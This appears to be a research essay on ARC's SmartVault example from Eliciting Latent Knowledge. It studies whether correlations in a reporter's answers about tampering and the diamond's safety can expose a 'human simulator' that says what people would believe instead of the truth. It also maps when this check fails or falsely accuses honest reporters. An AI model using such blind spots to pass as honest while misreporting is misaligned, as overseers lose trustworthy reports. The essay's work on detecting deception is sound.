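The covariance can be zero even though a person who sees a safe-looking diamond always treats the two causes as competing explanations. The average over all futures also includes a positive correlation, which can offset the negative one.

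Among the futures where the diamond looks safe, the human simulator nearly always reports exactly one cause, and the phi coefficient is −0.99. This is explaining away. But when the diamond is visibly gone, the simulator reports neither cause. Both causes are therefore more common in its answers about one kind of footage than about the other, which pushes the correlation upwards. The covariance is the sum of these two parts:

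from explaining away: −*ab* · *p*(1 − *q*)/*q*²

from the difference between the two kinds of footage: +*ab* · *p*(1 − *p*)/*q*²

The parts cancel if *p* equals *q*. In the example, they are −0.1225 and +0.0631, which leaves −0.0594.

The mismatch arises because one model determines how often the footage occurs and another is used to interpret it. A person whose model gives safe-looking footage a probability of 2% treats the two causes as nearly exclusive, because two rare events should hardly ever coincide. That would be reasonable if the footage were that rare. But when *X* is present, the footage appears half the time, and the human simulator still interprets each instance as a 2% event.

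The direct translator's answers avoid the problem because the predictor supplies both the footage and the causes. If we look only at futures where the diamond looks safe, the answers are correlated, with a phi coefficient of −0.71. This is Berkson's paradox, and it occurs even though the reporter is honest. The coefficient falls to zero once we add the futures in which the diamond is gone, so telling the reporters apart requires counting both kinds of future. The procedure Christiano and colleagues wrote does this, since it samples a starting situation and a sequence of actions, has the predictor generate the outcome, and only then asks the reporter.

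Looking at inputs with *X* separately is just as important. Across all inputs, the person correctly believes that the diamond looks safe 1.99% of the time, so *p* equals *q* and the human simulator's answers are uncorrelated. It would report tampering on 1% of all inputs and a safe diamond on 1%, which are the true rates. Its mistakes show up only among inputs selected for a property that the human's model handles badly.

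### The human simulator's average as a Jeffrey update

There is a standard rule in probability theory that produces the human simulator's average answers. Ordinary Bayesian updating applies when we learn that something definitely happened. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that only makes an event more or less probable, such as a glimpse of a piece of cloth by candlelight that suggests it is green. If the probability of *E* changes to *p*, the new probability of any other claim *h* is

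P_new(*h*) = *p* · P(*h* | *E*) + (1 − *p*) · P(*h* | not *E*)

For the human simulator, *E* is "the diamond looks safe". Its probability in the human's model is 1.99%, and the predictor's forecasts raise this to 49.51%. Applying Jeffrey's rule to the human's prior then gives the 24.9%, 24.9% and 0.25% in the table. The rule describes only the average of the simulator's answers, since each individual answer is an ordinary inference from footage that either shows a diamond or doesn't.

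The predictor affects the human simulator's answers only through *p*, the probability of the footage. Suppose *X* helped the vault stop robbers instead, so that the predictor gave a successful defence a probability of 49% and tampering 1%. The diamond would look safe just as often, so the human simulator's figures would all stay the same, while the direct translator's figures for the two causes would swap.

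The human's prior alone determines how the simulator splits the probability between the two causes. Suppose people thought tampering had a 0.1% chance and a successful defence 1%. With the original predictor, the human simulator would report a safe diamond in about 45% of futures and tampering in about 4.5%. The true figures would still be 1% and 49%. People who trusted their vault more would get more reports of a safe diamond, regardless of how well the vault worked.

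Jeffrey's rule is reasonable only if the new information leaves P(*h* | *E*) unchanged, and here it doesn't. A person who learned that the diamond looks safe half the time when *X* is present should suspect that *X* has some effect, rather than simply scale up both explanations. Christiano and colleagues write that a human would infer from the two probabilities of safe-looking footage that *X* somehow helps with tampering or with protecting the diamond.

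The human simulator never takes this step, because it reproduces what a person would conclude from one episode, and no single episode shows that *X* matters. Christiano and colleagues call it "myopic" because it optimizes its answers to be convincing for each input separately, without making them consistent across inputs.

### What the owner can learn without knowing the true rates

Suppose the vault's owner asks about many futures with *X*, and the human simulator answers 25% tampering and 25% safe. The owner expected 1% for each, but can't reject the answers on that basis. The predictor's forecasts show the diamond looking safe far more often than expected, so at least one of the causes must be more common than the owner thought. The owner built the reporter to find out which. A direct translator's answers, 49% tampering and 1% safe, would also be surprising.

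The owner can have good reason to expect a particular correlation without knowing either rate. Tampering and defence remain independent if *X* only makes tampering more likely, only makes a successful defence more likely, or acts on each of them separately. The table below shows three possible effects of *X*, all of which make the diamond look safe 49.51% of the time.

| What *X* does | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Phi |
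|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps tampering | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0 |
| Helps the defence | 1% | 49% | 0.49% | 0 |
| Helps both equally | 28.9% | 28.9% | 8.4% | 0 |
| Human simulator's answers in all three cases | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | −0.32 |

An honest reporter's answers would match whichever of the first three rows was true, but the human simulator's answers match none of them. The owner can therefore see that something is wrong without knowing which row is true.

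The owner could also find the problem by comparing the reported rates of the two causes with the predictor's forecast of how often the footage will look safe, even though neither reported rate is suspicious alone. The diamond looks safe whenever either cause is present, so the rate at which both occur together must equal the sum of their rates minus the rate of safe-looking footage. For the human simulator this is 24.88% + 24.88% − 49.51%, or 0.25%, far less than the 6% that independence would require.

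A thoughtful person might hold beliefs much like the human simulator's answers. Suppose someone knows that *X* makes the diamond look safe half the time, and thinks it equally likely that *X* helps tampering or helps the defence. Averaging the first two rows gives a 25% chance of tampering, a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, and a 0.49% chance of both, with a phi coefficient of −0.31. (These happen to round to the figures in ARC's appendix, although the footnote describes a different calculation.) The correlation is reasonable for that person because they are unsure what *X* does. The predictor's model already includes what *X* does, so the answers of a reporter that translated it would not reflect that uncertainty.

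This argument assumes the owner is right that *X* doesn't connect the two causes. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that tampering and defence would probably not be independent in reality, since the vault might have enough resources for only one of them. They therefore compare two explanations for an unexpected correlation. Either the reporter makes its inferences in a different model from the one that produced the forecasts, or the two causes are connected in a way the owner doesn't know about. The correlation is good evidence of a human simulator only if the owner has reason to think such a connection is unlikely.

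## When does the correlation change sign, shrink or disappear?

In ARC's example, the human simulator's answers about tampering and the diamond's safety have a phi coefficient of −0.32. The person gives tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each (*a* and *b*), so they expect the diamond to look safe about 2% of the time (*q*). The predictor gives that outcome a probability of about 50% (*p*). Other values for these probabilities can produce a much weaker correlation, none at all, or a strong positive one. The correlation depends just as much on how the reporter words its answers.

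### The size and direction of the gap

If either cause alone makes the diamond look safe and the person thinks them equally likely, the covariance formula reduces to

phi = *a*(*q* − *p*) / (*q* − *ap*)

With both causes at 1%, only the predictor's probability is left to vary:

| Predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe | Phi |
|---|---|
| 1% | +0.005 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | −0.01 |
| 10% | −0.04 |
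| 25% | −0.13 |
| 49.5% | −0.32 |
| 90% | −0.81 |

If a person's estimate of how common some rare footage is is off by a factor of two, the error produces almost no correlation. The correlation becomes noticeable only when the footage is common but surprises the person.

When the person expects the footage more often than the predictor does, the correlation is positive, but in this formula it cannot exceed *a*, so a strong positive correlation requires causes the person thinks are likely. Suppose they give each cause a 50% chance, and so expect a safe-looking diamond 75% of the time, while the predictor gives this a 25% chance. Out of 1,200 futures, the diamond looks safe in 300, which the simulator divides equally between tampering alone, a safe diamond alone, and both. It therefore reports each event in 200 futures and both in 100. Independence would give about 33 futures with both, so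 phi is positive, at +0.4.

We can also treat the gap as a piece of evidence. The simulator's average answers match the beliefs of a person who hasn't seen the footage but has received a report about it. The strength of the report is

*λ* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

which is how many times likelier the report is if the diamond looks safe than if it doesn't. In ARC's example *λ* is about 48, and in the 50% example it is 1/9. Druzdzel and Henrion showed that when causes combine as a noisy-OR, a report with *λ* above 1 makes them negatively correlated and a report with *λ* between 0 and 1 makes them positively correlated.

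*Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) explains the positive case with an invented fever that three types of mosquito carry. The fever often causes a rash. If you have no rash, you probably don't have the fever, so you probably weren't bitten by any infected mosquito. Learning that one type did bite you makes the fever more likely, which makes a bite from another type more likely too.

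Christiano and colleagues allow for a correlation of either sign. Their check counts how often each combination of four yes-or-no facts occurs: whether the actions have *X*, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The counts show whether the predictor forecasts reassuring footage more or less often than the person does, and therefore which sign to look for.

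### Causes that work together

Now suppose the diamond looks safe only if two locks both hold. The person gives each lock a 10% chance, so they expect to see the diamond 1% of the time, but the predictor says 50%. Out of 1,000 futures, the simulator reports that both locks held in the 500 where the diamond is there. In the other 500, it reports that each lock held about 45 times, but never both. Each lock therefore holds in 545 futures and both hold in 500, compared with 298 under independence. Phi is about +0.82, even though the footage is more common than the person expects, as in ARC's example. The formula for this case has the opposite sign:

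covariance = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)²

The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two kinds of footage, which contributes +0.207 to the covariance. When the diamond is there, both locks always held, so neither varies. When it is gone, the locks are negatively correlated, as the formulas in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) also imply, but this contributes only −0.004.

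The correlation among futures where the diamond looks safe doesn't determine the sign of the overall correlation. Suppose the diamond looks safe 1% of the time with neither cause, 5% with one and 25% with both, and the person gives each cause a 10% chance. Each cause multiplies the chance that the diamond looks safe by five, so the simulator's answers are independent among futures where it does, in line with the rule in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023). But if the predictor gives the diamond a 50% chance of looking safe, the overall correlation (phi) is +0.09.

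For two causes that are independent beforehand, the overall sign is that of

(*λ* − 1) × [*S* + (*λ* − 1) × *M*]

*M* is P(*E* | both) × P(*E* | neither) minus P(*E* | only *A*) × P(*E* | only *B*), the product rule for explaining away. *S* is the same expression with the two multiplications replaced by additions. *S* determines the correlation's sign when the gap is small, and *M* usually determines it when the footage is much more common than expected. If *S* and *M* have opposite signs, the correlation can change sign a second time. Druzdzel and Henrion show that this can happen at no more than one value of *λ* besides 1.

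For example, suppose each cause alone makes the diamond look safe 30% of the time and both together always do. If each cause has a 10% chance, the person expects reassuring footage 6.4% of the time. The correlation between the causes (phi) is +0.02 if the predictor gives such footage a 15% probability, zero at about 27%, and −0.55 at 90%. An owner who knew only that the footage was more common than expected could look for a correlation with the wrong sign.

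### Disagreements that leave no trace

The two models can agree on how often the diamond looks safe but disagree completely about why. Suppose the person gives a successful defence a 49% chance and tampering 1%, while the predictor gives them 1% and 49%. Both expect a safe-looking diamond 49.51% of the time. The human simulator reports a safe diamond in 49% of futures and tampering in 1%, with no correlation between the two. An honest reporter would give exactly the same answers about a vault that worked, but this diamond is safe only 1% of the time.

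ARC's example also relies on an owner who expects the vault to fail at least 98% of the time, and people who install a vault presumably trust it more than that. The test is weakest for a system that people already expect to work. Suppose the owner and the predictor both give the vault a 90% chance of stopping the robber, but the owner puts the probability of tampering at 0.1% and the predictor puts it at 49%. The probability that the diamond looks safe is then 90% for the owner and 95% for the predictor. Phi is only −0.007, although tampering hides a theft in 4.9% of futures.

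### How the reporter words its answers

The correlation is −0.32 if the simulator draws one complete story for each future, such as "there was tampering and the diamond is gone". The covariance is then the sum of about −0.123 from explaining away, among inputs with the same footage, and about +0.063 from differences between inputs. Some ways of answering remove the negative part and leave only the positive part.

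| How the human simulator answers | Correlation in ARC's example |
|---|---|
| Draws one complete story for each future | −0.32 |
| Draws the answer to each question separately | +0.34 |
| States a separate probability for each question | +1 |
| Names the single likeliest story | Often none |

A simulator that states separate probabilities for tampering and safety gives 50.3% for each when the diamond looks safe and 0% for each otherwise, so the two numbers are perfectly correlated. They would also be perfectly correlated for an honest reporter that knew only the footage and the predictor's probabilities. It would give 99% for tampering and 2% for safety when the diamond looks safe, and 0% for both otherwise. The correlation therefore can't be used to distinguish the simulator from this honest reporter.

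Sampling the two answers separately doesn't help, because the simulator can then answer "yes" to both. The answers no longer show explaining away, and their correlation changes sign.

The correlation can disappear if the simulator reports only the story the person finds most likely. If the person thinks a successful defence is even slightly more likely than tampering, the simulator always reports a safe diamond and no tampering when the footage is reassuring. Those answers don't vary, so they can't be correlated. If small differences between inputs made each story the most likely one half the time, phi would be −0.33.

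People may well answer in this way. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may have a cold or be allergic to a cat. Some people traced the effect of each clue from one event to the next, but more often people put together one or a few complete stories, such as that Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and a dog left the paw prints. A simulator that copied this habit might give only the best story.

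A similar problem occurs in variational autoencoders, neural networks that summarise each input as a probability distribution over a few hidden variables. Many methods penalise dependence between these variables. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) found that stronger penalties generally made values sampled from the distributions less dependent, while the averages of the distributions became more dependent. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains theoretically why independence in the samples doesn't guarantee independence in the averages. Likewise, independence in a reporter's sampled answers doesn't guarantee independence in its stated probabilities.

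An owner whose reporter states probabilities can recover the negative correlation by also asking how likely it is that both events happened.

### Causes the person never thought of

A person who sees something surprising may suspect a cause they haven't thought of, rather than tampering or a successful defence. Noisy-OR models represent this with a leak, the probability that the effect occurs without any of the listed causes. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) compares the leak to a residual category. ARC's Game of Life example also has a residual category, since its imaginary humans label confusing patterns simply "active" or "stable".

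Adding a leak ("something odd happened") leaves the covariance formula unchanged but raises *q*, because the person now expects reassuring footage more often. It also gives the simulator another possible explanation. If the leak has a 1% chance, like the other two causes, phi between tampering and safety weakens from −0.32 to −0.19. If it has a 10% chance, phi is only −0.03. Some of the correlation is now between tampering and "something odd" (phi is −0.14), but the owner would have to ask about "something odd" to detect it.

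Answers of this kind aren't necessarily evasive. Christiano and colleagues would accept an AI that describes events outside a person's understanding as "something beyond my ken", provided it gets the basics right. But a model is harder to catch with this test if it is predicting the beliefs of an open-minded person than if it is predicting those of someone who is sure there are only two possibilities.

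If the person has no such category, an unknown cause can make the honest direct translator look like the faulty reporter. Suppose *X* leads an accomplice to project a hologram of the diamond, which the person has never considered, while tampering and a successful defence stay at 1% each and the diamond still looks safe 49.51% of the time. The human simulator gives the same answers as before, with phi at −0.32. The direct translator's answers about the two familiar causes are independent, but in 4,752 of 10,000 futures the diamond looks safe and the translator reports neither cause, which the owner would think impossible. Comparing the reported causes with the footage would therefore count against the direct translator, while the correlation would still count in its favour.

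### Observations with many possible values

Real footage can differ in many ways besides whether a diamond appears, but only differences that affect the person's conclusions matter. Jeffrey's rule still gives the simulator's average answers, because the general form in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) covers any number of possible observations.

Suppose a meter shows how many of two locks held, but not which ones. The person gives each lock an independent 50% chance.

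| Chance that the meter reads 0, 1 or 2 | Phi between the simulator's answers |
|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% (as the person expects) | 0 |
| 25%, 75%, 0% | −0.6 |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | +0.6 |
| 49%, 42%, 9% | 0 |

In the second row, the predictor and the person both expect at least one lock to hold 75% of the time, but they disagree about how often both locks will hold, and the answers are strongly correlated. An owner who compared only the coarse probabilities would miss this disagreement. In the last row, the meter readings differ from what the person expects, but the answers are still independent, because these are the readings the person would expect if each lock held 30% of the time. So with richer observations, zero correlation no longer means that the two models agree about what the camera or meter will show.

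### The same comparison in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians use a closely related fact to check their models. A model's posterior is its set of beliefs after seeing some data. If we generate data from the model itself and average the posteriors, we get the prior back:

prior(*θ*) = average of P(*θ* | *y*) over data *y* generated by the model

This is why the human simulator's answers are uncorrelated when the predictor's forecasts match the person's expectations. The average is then the person's prior, in which the two causes are independent.

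In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) use this fact to find errors in statistical software. They draw a value from the prior, simulate data using that value, have the software draw a set of values from the posterior, and record where the original value ranks in that set. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. Too many middle ranks mean the software's posteriors are too wide on average, and too many extreme ranks mean they are too narrow. Because the data come from the model, the method tests the calculation, not whether the model is true.

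ARC's case is closer to checking a model against real data, except that the model is the person's and the predictor's forecasts take the place of the data. In *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, Seth, Murray and Williams (2017) infer the hidden variables from observed data, pool those that share a prior, and compare them with that prior. If the model fits, the two should match. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* describes a similar comparison in neuroscience, using recordings from the visual cortex of ferrets. Spontaneous activity may reflect the animal's prior, and activity during viewing may reflect its posterior. Spontaneous activity resembled the average activity during viewing, and the resemblance was stronger in older animals and specific to natural scenes.

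The vault's owner can't use the full comparison, because *X* may have changed how often each cause occurs. The owner can check only whether the two causes are independent. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) makes the general point that the quantities a statistician compares determine which errors the check can find.

The statistical check can also miss a system that ignores its data. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) points out that software that ignores the data and returns the prior will pass a check that compares the average with the prior. Similarly, a reporter that ignored the footage and drew its answers from the person's prior would show no correlation, so the correlation test wouldn't rule it out, although its training labels would.

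A mismatch doesn't show which part of a model is wrong, either. In VAEs, the aggregate posterior is the average of the posteriors over the training data. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes how training pushes it towards the prior but often fails to make the two match, and proposes a more flexible prior to close the gap. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, keep the simple prior and test whether the aggregate posterior generates realistic data. In one experiment, they fitted a model that assumed a single bell-shaped cluster to data that had two. Data generated from the prior failed their check, but data generated from the aggregate posterior passed.

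The wrong prior did little harm there because each data point had ten measurements with little noise, enough to determine its two hidden values. In the vault, the footage looks the same after tampering as after a successful defence, so the simulator relies on the person's prior to divide the probability between the two. If the footage showed which had happened, the simulator would give the honest answers and the correlation would vanish, however wrong the person's prior was.

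## Can an honest reporter show the same correlation?

An honest reporter can produce a correlation as strong as a human simulator's. This can happen when the tester chose the futures badly or mixed different circumstances together, when the two causes are connected, or when events that are independent in the predictor's terms are not independent in human terms. An owner who treated every such correlation as proof of dishonesty would reject honest reporters.

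### Keeping only the reassuring futures

Suppose a tester studying tampering discards every future in which the diamond is visibly gone, because those futures don't fool anyone. In ARC's example, this leaves 4,951 of the 10,000 futures with property *X*.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, of futures with tampering | 49 of 4,900 (1%) | 25 of 2,488 (1%) |
| Diamond safe, of futures without tampering | 51 of 51 (100%) | 2,463 of 2,463 (100%) |
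| Phi in these futures | −0.71 | −0.99 |
| Phi in all 10,000 futures | 0 | −0.32 |

If there was no tampering, the diamond must be safe, or it wouldn't look safe. Both reporters' answers follow this rule, so both are strongly correlated. When either cause alone makes the diamond look safe, the correlation in the filtered set is

phi = −√((1 − *t*)(1 − *s*))

where *t* and *s* are the probabilities of tampering and of a safe diamond, before filtering, in the model that supplies the answers. The product under the root is the probability that neither happens, which is also the probability that the diamond is visibly gone. The predictor puts this at 50.49% and the human at 98.01%, and the square roots are 0.71 and 0.99.

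A fixed cutoff for phi therefore can't separate the reporters in a filtered set. If the predictor also expected the diamond to vanish 98% of the time, the honest answers would have a phi of −0.99 too. An owner who knew how often the diamond vanished could calculate the phi expected from honest answers and compare it with the observed one, but finding that rate requires counting the futures the tester threw away.

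A partial filter distorts the correlation less than a complete one. If the tester keeps one in ten of the futures where the diamond is gone, the direct translator's phi is −0.18. Counting each of those futures ten times brings phi back to zero, but no correction is possible if the filter removes them all.

*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* points out that conditioning on a consequence of a collider also makes the collider's causes dependent. This makes it easy to apply such a filter by accident. In the vault, people's ratings are a consequence of how the footage looks, so a test set of highly rated episodes is filtered by how the footage looks, even if nobody looked at the diamond when choosing the episodes.

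The remedy is to choose test cases only by things that are fixed before the outcome. These include the first part of the video, the actions, and *X*, which is a property of the actions. The later footage, the ratings and any complaints from the owner come too late. In Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode for ordinary training, a person picks each question after seeing the outcome, and should pick one they can answer unambiguously. Reusing those question-episode pairs for a correlation test would reintroduce the filter. ARC's consistency check avoids this by applying the same question to every forecast.

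### Plans chosen because they look good

The SmartVault's planner is also a filter, since it searches for plans whose forecast footage people will like. If the tester reuses the forecasts the planner used to choose its plans, nearly all of those forecasts will show a diamond, and the problem is the same as before. Generating new forecasts for the chosen plans fixes this, but the choice of plans can still create a correlation.

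Suppose the planner considers 10,000 plans. One in a hundred contains a tampering trick and, independently, one in a hundred contains a strong defence. Each works 90% of the time. Tampering has a 1% chance of succeeding without the trick, and protection has a 1% chance of succeeding without the defence.

| The plan contains | Plans | Tampering | Diamond safe | Diamond looks safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
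| Both | 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Tampering trick only | 99 | 90% | 1% | 90.1% |
| Strong defence only | 99 | 1% | 90% | 90.1% |
| Neither | 9,801 | 1% | 1% | 2% |

A planner that accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of good footage will keep the first 199. If the tester asks an honest reporter about new forecasts from all of them, the phi coefficient is about −0.79, although the correlation across all 10,000 plans is zero. As in Berkson's hospital example, selection creates the correlation, because each plan was accepted for one reason or the other, and hardly any for both.

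Testing each plan separately solves the problem because the honest answers are independent within any one of these plans. If the human still gives each cause a 1% chance, the human simulator's answers about a plan with only the tampering trick have a phi of −0.81. The tester can then keep using the plans the planner selects, which is useful because a random plan rarely involves tampering. Christiano and colleagues also expect random sampling to be inefficient and suggest choosing the tests adversarially.

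### Causes that really are connected

Even with a perfect test set, the check relies on the human being right to treat tampering and a successful defence as independent. This is doubtful because thieves often get away with the diamond by tampering. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals only if the theft will go unnoticed. Suppose such a robber tampers successfully and takes the diamond on half of all nights, and leaves with nothing on the rest. The diamond is safe on exactly the nights without tampering, so the honest answers have a phi of −1.

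Now suppose the owner knows both rates but thinks the two events are unrelated. The owner then expects the diamond to look safe 75% of the time, while the predictor correctly predicts 100%. Out of 1,200 futures, the human simulator reports tampering in 800, a safe diamond in 800, and both in 400. Its phi is therefore −0.5, which makes the honest reporter look more suspicious than the human simulator.

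This contradicts a footnote in ARC's report. ARC concedes there that the vault might have the resources for only one of the two, but still claims that the human simulator will "always" imply a larger negative correlation than the direct translator, as long as reassuring footage is more common than the human expects. This is true for some vaults with limited resources, but not all. Suppose the human knows that tampering and a successful defence never occur together, and gives each a 1% chance. If *X* raises the chance of tampering to 49%, phi is −0.10 for the direct translator and −0.33 for the human simulator. But if *X* raises both chances to 25%, phi is −0.33 for both reporters.

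The direction of the probability gap doesn't settle the matter either. If the owner is right about how often each cause occurs and wrong only about their independence, then

*p* − *q* = −(true covariance)

where *p* and *q* are again the predictor's and the human's probabilities that the diamond looks safe. A real negative connection makes reassuring footage more common than the owner expects and also makes honest answers negatively correlated. A human simulator produces the same combination.

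The size of the gap is more informative. When each cause has a 1% chance, a connection that stops them from coinciding raises the chance of a safe-looking diamond only from 1.99% to 2%. In ARC's example the predicted chance is 49.5%, so *X* must have changed how often at least one of the causes occurs. A connection could also exist, but it can't be the main explanation for the footage.

The owner can also assume something weaker than independence. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person might know only that a probability lies within some range, or that two things are close to independent. In ARC's example, the human simulator reports a safe diamond in 1% of futures with tampering and 33% of futures without it. An owner might be confident only that tampering could at most halve the chance of a safe diamond. Given the overall rates of tampering and safe diamonds that the simulator reports,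 the most negative phi this allows is −0.14, so the simulator's −0.32 would still be suspicious. The robber who steals only after tampering breaks this weaker assumption too, so the owner has to know something about how thieves behave.

### Mixing different circumstances

Two causes can be independent within each circumstance and still be correlated when a tester pools the circumstances. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association appears, disappears or reverses when groups are merged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the example of sleeping in one's clothes and waking up with a headache, which are correlated in the population but not among people who drank the same amount the night before. *Simpson paradox*, an entry on a researcher's wiki, gives the statistician Karl Pearson's correlations between skull length and breadth, which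 were 0.087 among males and −0.042 among females, but 0.197 when he combined the two groups.

Suppose *X* corrupts the camera in vaults with old software but helps lock the door in vaults with new software. An honest reporter answers questions about 10,000 futures for each kind of vault.

| Futures with *X* | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 4,900 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
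| New software | 100 | 4,900 | 49 | 0 |
| All 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 98 | −0.31 |

The human simulator's phi for the same 20,000 futures would be −0.32, so a tester who ignored the software version could hardly tell the two reporters apart. Pooling the two versions can also create a positive correlation. If *X* raised the probability of each cause to 49% with the new software and left each at 1% with the old, the honest reporter's phi would be +0.31.

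For two groups in which the causes are independent, the covariance after pooling is

*w*(1 − *w*) × (*t*₁ − *t*₂) × (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

Here *w* is the first group's share of the futures, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the rates of tampering in the two groups, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the rates of a safe diamond. The correlation is negative if the group with the higher rate of tampering has a lower rate of safe diamonds, and positive if it has a higher one. If either rate is the same in both groups, there is no correlation.

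The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem to the same effect for medical trials. If men and women are equally likely to get a treatment, then combining their results can't create or reverse an association between treatment and recovery. Researchers can arrange this because they decide who gets the treatment. The vault's owner doesn't decide which futures contain tampering, so the owner has to split the futures into groups instead.

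The same article reports simulations by Pavlides and Perlman suggesting that associations reverse in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. This is not very reassuring about the vault, because the test can fail without a reversal. Independent causes become at least slightly correlated whenever both of their rates differ between the groups.

Testing one starting situation and one plan at a time removes all the differences the owner can see, but not the ones the predictor is unsure about. If the predictor doesn't know whether tonight's robber is an expert, some of the futures it forecasts for the same plan will contain an expert and others an amateur. Experts tamper more often and are harder to stop, so the honest answers will be negatively correlated. The owner could ask the reporter how skilled the robber was in each future and split the futures by its answer, but then the test would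 depend on the reporter's honesty, which is what it is supposed to check.

### Independence lost in translation

*X* may be a mixture. Suppose the owner sees only that the vault's computer reads some memory location repeatedly, while the predictor distinguishes two patterns of reading, one that corrupts the camera and one that speeds up the door lock. The table above then describes cases within the single category "repeated reads", which the owner can't split because they have no concept for either pattern.

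Statisticians meet this problem when they sort continuous measurements into categories. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, consider two quantities that are independent once a third is known exactly. If a researcher knows only each one's broad category, the first two can appear dependent, because the third still varies within its category and affects them both. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that a standard test run on the categories therefore checks whether the categories are conditionally independent, which is different from whether the original quantities are.

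Sun and colleagues can correct for this by assuming that a joint normal distribution, a multidimensional bell curve, underlies the categories. They then estimate the original correlations from how often each combination of categories occurs. The vault's owner has no comparable formula relating "repeated reads" or "tampering" to the predictor's internal state.

Adding measurements together can also destroy independence. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) studies measurements that combine many cells. Suppose two cells share 2 units of a regulator, and each cell makes two products, both in amounts equal to the square of its share. The totals are 2 of each product if each cell has 1 unit, and 4 of each if one cell has both units. The total amount of regulator is the same in both cases, but the two products rise and fall together. In a single cell,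 once we know the amount of regulator, knowing the amount of one product doesn't help us predict the other. The paper proves that independence survives adding when the relationships are linear. For example, if each cell made both products in amounts equal to its share, the totals would always be 2.

Two human concepts may also depend on the same event in the predictor's model. Suppose the predictor models three independent events: a power surge (50%), a routine that edits the video (10%) and a routine that locks the door (90%). The human counts it as tampering if either the surge or the editing routine alters the video. The diamond is safe only if the door locks and there is no surge. Tampering then occurs in 55% of futures, a safe diamond in 45%, and both in 4.5%, which gives a phi of −0.82. This connection is real in human terms, and the direct translator is right to report it, but the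 predictor's Bayes net has no arrow between the editing routine and the door lock.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure its concepts will translate into another's. They suppose that two agents give the same probabilities to some set of observations but explain them with different latent variables. One agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the other's if it accounts for all the dependence between separate parts of the observations and can be determined from each part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. We can determine the temperature from any large region of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one region don't help us predict those of another.

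If concepts meet these conditions exactly and are independent under one agent's model, they would also be independent under the other's. Both agents could determine the concepts from the same observations, and they agree on how likely those observations are, so they would also agree on how often the concepts occur together. Undetectable tampering doesn't meet the conditions, because the footage doesn't reveal it. ARC's test also needs the predictor and the human to disagree about the footage, whereas Wentworth and Lorell assume agreement on the observations they use. Their guarantee might still cover other parts of the vault, but not the case the test is for.

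Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what the translation should do, or even why we should expect one to exist. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question is about something with no counterpart in the AI's model. If no clear translation exists, a correlation may come from the choice of translation, and it would be hard to say whether that choice was dishonest.

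### Choosing between the two explanations

The owner still has to choose between the two explanations that Christiano and colleagues gave. Either the reporter reasons in a different model from the predictor's, or the world has this pattern "for reasons I don't understand". We can compare these like any other hypotheses. Suppose the owner initially thinks the reporter is equally likely to be honest or a human simulator, and that a simulator would certainly produce the correlation. If an honest reporter had a 5% chance of producing it, the owner should become 95% confident that the reporter is a simulator. If that chance was 50%, the owner should be only 67% confident.

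The owner can lower this chance by choosing cases without looking at the outcome and by testing one plan at a time. It is harder to know that *X* doesn't connect the two causes, whether directly, through some hidden circumstance, or through the way human concepts divide up the predictor's world. The owner has a particular reason to be unsure about this, because the probability gap that makes the test possible also shows that their understanding of *X* is wrong. They need to be confident that they are wrong only about how much *X* affects each cause, not about whether it links them.

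Knowledge of the vault's design could justify that confidence. If the camera and the door lock run on separate computers with separate power supplies, a trick that corrupts the camera's memory probably won't affect the lock. If they share a memory chip, the same corruption could easily reach both, so an honest reporter's answers would be correlated.

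## Do people and language models actually explain away?

ARC's calculation assumes that the human simulator imitates someone who applies the rules of probability perfectly. But the training labels come from real people, who usually explain away less than they should and sometimes not at all. People also tend to think that independent causes occur together. Most language models in recent tests make neither mistake. The correlation in a human simulator's answers depends on whether it has learned to imitate people's actual answers or to reason perfectly from their assumptions.

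### How much explaining away is rational

Weak explaining away is a mistake only if it doesn't fit the person's other beliefs. In ARC's example, seeing a safe-looking diamond raises the probability of each cause from 1% to about 50%, so learning that one occurred should lower the probability of the other a lot. If each cause started at 90%, seeing the diamond would raise each to only about 91%, and learning that one occurred would lower the other by about one point, which hardly anyone would notice.

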